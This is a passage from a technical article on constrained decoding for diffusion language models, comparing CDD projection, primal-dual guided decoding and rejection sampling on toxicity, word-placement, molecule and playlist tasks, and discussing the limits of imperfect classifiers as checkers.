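C is the set of permitted texts, and the arg max takes the most probable token at each position. If the model gives a forbidden word a probability of 0.6 and a harmless one 0.4, the projection only needs to move them to about 0.5 each, a KL divergence of 0.02. If the probabilities start at 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37.

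For a score g that must stay at or below a threshold τ, CDD searches for y by gradient descent on

$$\mathrm{KL}(x' \,\|\, y) + \lambda\,\Delta + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\Delta^2, \qquad \Delta = \max(0,\; g(y) - \tau)$$

The multiplier λ grows while the text violates the threshold, as in MuCoLa, and the weight μ on the squared violation grows too. The Gumbel-softmax trick makes the choice of tokens differentiable.

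In the toxicity test, the models continued 1,000 toxic prompts. CDD used MDLM, a masked diffusion model with 110 million parameters. Gemma 3, a larger language model, rated coherence out of 100.

| | Toxicity above 0.25 | Toxicity above 0.5 | Median perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33.2% | 21.6% | 18.0 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 16.1% | 8.4% | 34.1 | 18.9 |
| GPT-2 with FUDGE, strongest setting | 30.6% | 19.6% | 19.2 | 38.9 |
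| MDLM | 32.1% | 23.2% | 39.8 | 20.0 |
| CDD, limit 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 45.4 | 20.2 |

PPLM halved GPT-2's violations but also reduced its coherence by more than half. CDD eliminated all of MDLM's violations without lowering its coherence, but even without CDD, MDLM's text was about as incoherent as GPT-2's was with PPLM.

Rejection sampling would probably have taken less compute than CDD here. MDLM met the 0.25 limit 67.9 per cent of the time, so discarding failures would take about 1.5 attempts per accepted text on average and leave no violations. In a test of CDD's settings on 200 samples, Cardei and colleagues' chosen configuration took a median of 12 seconds per text but an average of 259, because a minority of texts needed long searches. Some prompts may rarely produce an acceptable text, and projection could still be worthwhile for those.

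Projection is easier to justify when compliance is rare. A larger version of MDLM failed 97.5 per cent of the time when asked to put a given word at a set position, such as third from last, so it would need about 40 attempts per success. CDD never failed, and perplexity rose only from 21.9 to 26.6. It didn't need a gradient search, because the projection finds the right position and makes the required word the most probable one there. CDD also made no errors when asked how many times a letter occurs in a word, but a separate program counted the letters and supplied the answer.

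For molecules, CDD kept every valid output within a limit on how hard the molecule is to synthesise. But under the strictest limit, only 353 outputs were valid molecules, compared with 895 from the unconstrained model. CDD enforced only the synthesis limit and left the chemical grammar to the model.

The theory promises less than zero violations. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, had already projected after every step of a diffusion model, with guaranteed convergence for convex sets. A set is convex if every blend of two members is also a member. Permitted texts don't form such a set, since a blend of "cat" and "dog" can decode to "cog". CDD's theorem relaxes the condition to, roughly, a set in which every nearby draft has a single closest point. It also requires small steps and a bound G on the model's gradients. The distance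 D to the permitted set then obeys

$$D_{\text{new}} \le (1 - \alpha)\,D_{\text{old}} + \alpha^2 G^2$$

where α is proportional to the step size. If α stays at 0.1 and G is 1, the bound settles at 0.1, not at zero. The theorem therefore promises that drafts get close to the permitted set, while the evidence for zero violations on requirements such as toxicity comes from experiments.

### Primal-dual decoding: a target on average

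Tomasi, Moor and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, avoid the inner search. Their method gives each token j a fixed score b<sub>j</sub> for its contribution to a total, such as 1 for an ocean word and 0 for any other. It then reweights the model's probabilities at every step:

$$\tilde{p}(j) \propto p(j)\,e^{\lambda b_j}$$

The multiplier λ increases when the text falls behind its target and decreases when it catches up. A λ of 3 raises the probability of an ocean word from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. If a 256-token story needs ten ocean words, it should gain one about every 26 tokens. With the update rate η set to 2, λ grows to nearly five times its starting value after twenty tokens without an ocean word. If the next token is an ocean word, λ drops to 0.7 times its starting value.

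Tomasi and colleagues compared the method with three alternatives: a fixed bias, a gradient-based version of Schiff and colleagues' classifier guidance, and CDD. The stories had to contain at least ten ocean words from a list of 18, and the molecules had to reach a given weight. The playlist figure is the share of generated tracks in the requested subgenre.

| | Stories | Molecules | Playlists | Sampling time |
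|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.5% | 29.4% | 1.1% | 1.00× |
| Fixed bias | 81.9% | 41.4% | 1.7% | 1.03× |
| Classifier guidance | 0.0% | 42.8% | 1.9% | 1.09× |
| CDD | 38.0% | 42.2% | 9.2% | 7.28× |
| Primal-dual | 92.1% | 48.5% | 9.3% | 1.03× |

CDD's 38 per cent shows that it doesn't achieve zero violations in every setting, although its rivals ran this test and may not have tuned it as its developers would. On stories, a fixed bias accounts for most of the gain, and adjusting it adds about ten percentage points. The classifier's gradient had no effect because it was too smooth to single out 18 words.

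The guarantee covers the expected total, not each text. If half the stories contained twenty ocean words and half contained none, the average would be ten, but half the stories would still fail. The average may also fall short, though the theory bounds by how much. A larger η tightens the bound but allows the text to depart further from the base model. The method also needs a requirement that can be broken down into scores for individual tokens, which rules out most grammars.

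For strict compliance, Tomasi and colleagues suggest adding rejection sampling or a final check to steering. On the stories, the steered model would need about 1.1 attempts per success, compared with about 200 for the unconstrained model.

### When no exact checker exists

Suresh and colleagues note that toxicity falls outside the formal languages that an automaton can describe. No program can decide with certainty whether a text is toxic, so CDD enforces a limit on a classifier's score. The classifier is a version of the 1.3-billion-parameter language model GPT-Neo trained on labelled comments. The reported violation rates appear to come from the same classifier. This favours CDD in the comparison, because CDD constrained that classifier's score directly, while PPLM and FUDGE steered with their own classifiers.

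Suppose a checker misses 10 per cent of toxic texts and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of harmless ones. Rejection sampling with this checker outputs only texts that pass, so the system records zero violations even though some of those texts are toxic. If 5 per cent of the model's texts are toxic, about one in 190 accepted texts is toxic. If hostile prompts raise the toxic share to 50 per cent, more than 9 per cent of accepted texts are toxic.

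A gradient search against the checker could do worse, because it can also find outputs that the checker misjudges and the unguided model would rarely write. For the molecules, Cardei and colleagues guarded against this by searching with a trained model and scoring the results with separate chemistry software. For toxicity, the available independent checks are other classifiers and human readers, which also make mistakes.
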